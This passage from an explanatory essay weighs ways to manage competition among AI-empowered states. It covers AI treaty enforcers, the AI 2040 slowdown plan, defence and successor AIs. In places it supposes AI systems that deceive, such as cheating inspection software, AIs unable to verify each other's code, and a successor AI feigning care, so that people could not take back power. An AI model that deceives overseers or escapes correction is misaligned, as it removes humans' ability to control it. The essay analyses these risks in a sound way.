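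An agreement on AI could fail in the same way. A government might hide how capable its systems are, and a country that slowed down could find that its rival had used the time to get ahead.

### How AI could help them

AI systems can delete what they have learned, which people can't do on purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that each side could give its secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. If the terms favored one side, its rival could still guess that it had some hidden strength, such as a new weapon, but wouldn't learn how the weapon worked. Both sides would have to trust the computers that ran the delegates.

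Assadi describes a proposal to address the commitment problem by making countries deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. In the example, A could gain at most 25 by making new demands, so a deposit of 30 would be enough to deter it. Somebody has to hold the deposit, and future cryptographic systems might do this without the need for a government that both sides trust.

Rivals might also build a "treaty bot", a machine that enforces their agreement by itself. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, an American and a Chinese superintelligence similarly design a third AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, whatever orders it later receives. People would have to make sure the treaty protected them as well as the two AIs.

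It may be hard to build such a machine with an adversary. Assadi recounts a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The software was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and report only whether the two matched. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country that used it could have kept its warheads while claiming to dismantle them.

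Some futurists expect AIs to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this would work, because an AI built like today's systems might not understand its own network much better than people understand their brains. Technology could also improve deception faster than it improves detection.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each country's AI agents follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. The countries wouldn't need to build a joint enforcer, but each would still need evidence that the other's agents refuse orders that would break the treaty. They would also have to agree on how an agent should interpret unclear wording, and whether a government is responsible when its agent misinterprets the treaty.

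MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI could enforce a binding agreement indefinitely, even after both sides had come to regret it. A treaty that limits competition therefore needs a way to change its terms, but if the terms are too easy to change, the commitment problem returns.

### A plan for a verified slowdown

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is the most detailed recent attempt to describe such an agreement. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is meant to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

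Kokotajlo explained the plan to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Countries would ban very fast progress driven by automated AI research. Developers would publish what happens in their research data centres but keep conversations with customers private. Several companies in several countries could reach a similar level of AI capability, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did.

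Plan A also includes measures to make a broken agreement less dangerous. After years of delay, the world would have far more computing power, so a renewed race could be even faster than the one the agreement stopped. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy its rival's new data centres if the deal failed. Each side could control switches for doing this, or the data centres could be built in other countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. For example, American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

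Kokotajlo thinks inspection is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. A secret project with all of the remaining 1% would need about eight years to do the computing that the declared centres could do in a month.

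That slows cheating but doesn't make a long pause safe. In Plan A, developers stop in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, and can wait indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A secret project could continue during the pause, so inspectors would eventually have to find the hidden chips.

Plan A would limit the race to superintelligence without ending competition. Companies would still compete for customers. In the scenario, countries are allowed to double their economies every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live partly on a "citizens' dividend". People would gain time and income, but governments and companies would depend much less on their labour, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The plan therefore does more to prevent a sudden loss of control than a gradual loss of values.

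Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that anything like its proposal happens. Kokotajlo thinks that if it did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. These figures imply a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

### Who gives up the lead?

The US and Chinese governments share some fears, including large-scale manipulation and AI that its operators can't control, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva.

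Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that countries facing a common danger still have to settle who stays ahead. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, which makes it attractive in Beijing and hard to accept in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. The objection is strong because inspecting whether countries keep a bargain doesn't settle how much each should get.

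One reply is that AI could make everyone so rich that the exact division matters less. Suppose a country would have 40 times its present wealth if it cooperated, 100 times if it raced and won, and no more than it has now if it raced and lost. If its leaders value each doubling of wealth equally, they should race only if their chance of winning is above 80%. If they value every extra unit equally, as an AI that wants paperclips might, they should race if the chance is above 39%. The argument is therefore strongest while the decision-makers value wealth as humans do, and even then it may not persuade leaders who care about rank or fear conquest.

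Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, so slower American research would slow them too. This would avoid some of the bargaining, but American leaders would have to take a risk before China does.

In 2026, governments mostly moved away from the slowdown that Altman and Amodei had asked for. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the Trump administration issued two executive actions that favoured voluntary measures and rapid adoption. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The United Nations planned another session of its AI forum for May 2027, and China hoped to build alternative institutions.

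### Living behind a strong defence

Communities that can easily defend themselves don't need their rivals' consent to keep their way of life. Assadi offers a possible precedent in the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by foraging. Farming peoples took over the good land on the major continents, but for a long time their ships couldn't reach the most isolated islands. The islanders' way of life was no more competitive than that of other foragers, and distance protected it only until navigation improved.

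Weapons can also protect a weaker power. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it much more influence than its economy alone would. Such protection may not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country with an effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that expected this might strike before the defence was ready.

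To ignore its competitors on Earth, a community would need secure borders, secure supplies of food, energy and computer chips, and protection from hacking, propaganda and engineered diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stocks of protective equipment, and systems to detect new pathogens. These measures would be useful even if competition never threatened anyone's values.

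But defending a border can't keep out a neighbour's waste heat. If fusion power plants produced half as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, the planet would warm by about 25°C, which would harm even communities that wanted no part in such growth. So on Earth, defence can reduce the need for agreements but probably can't replace them.

In space, distance may favour defenders, and settlers could also surround their star system with dust that would destroy a ship arriving near the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse say star systems appear easier to defend than to attack, but they know of no standard analysis of the question. Carlsmith and Greenblatt disagree about how much to rely on this advantage against locust-like agents. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them.

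A strong defence could also make the first division of space permanent. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and a country that captured much of the rest could dominate everyone else without attacking them. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun produces in a minute. Once such launches are possible, people may have very little time to negotiate, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want international agreements about space well before then.

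Strong defences would also protect rulers who mistreat the people or digital minds inside their borders, and outsiders could not easily help the victims. A world of secure communities would keep more ways of life than a singleton, including some that almost everyone else finds terrible. Its founders might therefore want minimum rules, such as a ban on torture and a right to leave, in place before strong defences make them impossible to enforce.

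### Successors worth having

People may not be able to secure any of these conditions. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce its probability. If competition shapes history so strongly that leaders have little choice, their efforts to stop it may also have little effect.

Another option is to accept that competition will continue and try to influence who takes part. People could create successors whose own flourishing they would welcome, instead of an AI that pursues exact human wishes forever. Parents do something similar when they pass on values and knowledge and hope their children will use them well in situations the parents couldn't plan for.

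This could work only if early choices have effects that competition doesn't erase. They sometimes do, because much of any competitor's environment consists of other competitors. In a country where everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right will crash, even though driving on the right would work just as well if everybody did it. A custom of keeping promises might survive among AIs in the same way if AIs that broke their promises lost their partners. Animals also still have features that evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since.

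Ems would be promising successors because they would start out with human values, but engineers probably won't be able to build them before human-level AI. Researchers could instead try to learn how the brain produces affection and concern for others, and build AI that works similarly. This would be easier if the mechanism is simple, but nobody knows whether it is. Researchers might also simulate the evolution of social creatures, though this would be very hard to do in time, and the simulated creatures might suffer.

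All of this research takes time. Agreements like Plan A could provide some of it even if they eventually broke down. AI systems with narrow abilities could help by detecting uncontrolled AIs and repairing software flaws before such AIs exploited them. But the longer careful developers wait, the further they may fall behind their rivals, so they can't delay indefinitely unless those rivals cooperate.

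Improving successors can be worthwhile even for people who would much rather stop the competition. Suppose there is a 60% chance that competition decides the future, and that the future is worth 10 out of 100 if it does and 90 if it doesn't. Lowering that chance by three percentage points gains 2.4 points of value on average. Improving successors so that the competitive future is worth 20 instead of 10 gains 6. Trying to prevent the competition would gain more if a treaty could lower the chance by 20 percentage points, or if nobody knew how to improve successors.

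This approach resembles Hanson's view of AIs as descendants, except that people would choose which traits to pass on. They could choose badly. An AI might talk warmly about friendship but feel nothing, and people who had handed power to it might be unable to take it back.

### Priorities under each view

Planners who disagree about competition will spend their effort on different things, and each can make a different serious mistake.

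| View of competition | Priority it implies | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| It will reshape values, as it has before | Keep shared laws and markets, and help AIs inherit a lot from people | Accepting a loss that people would have rejected if they had understood it |
| It will remove most of what people care about | Limit it through a world authority or binding agreements while people still have leverage | Creating a lasting tyranny to prevent a smaller danger |
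| Good values can compete as well as any others | Solve alignment, secure property and save resources for later | Finding out too late that a ruthless or careless rival had an advantage |
| It produces cooperative, recognisable minds | Keep AIs similar in power, able to remember past dealings and able to punish cheats | Assuming that AIs that cooperate with each other will also care about people |
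| Several rival AIs are safer than one | Prevent any AI from dominating, use independent monitors and keep human bargaining power | Relying on rivals that share the same flaw or no longer need people |
| Nobody can stop it | Create successors worth having and buy time to do it well | Giving up control that people could have kept |
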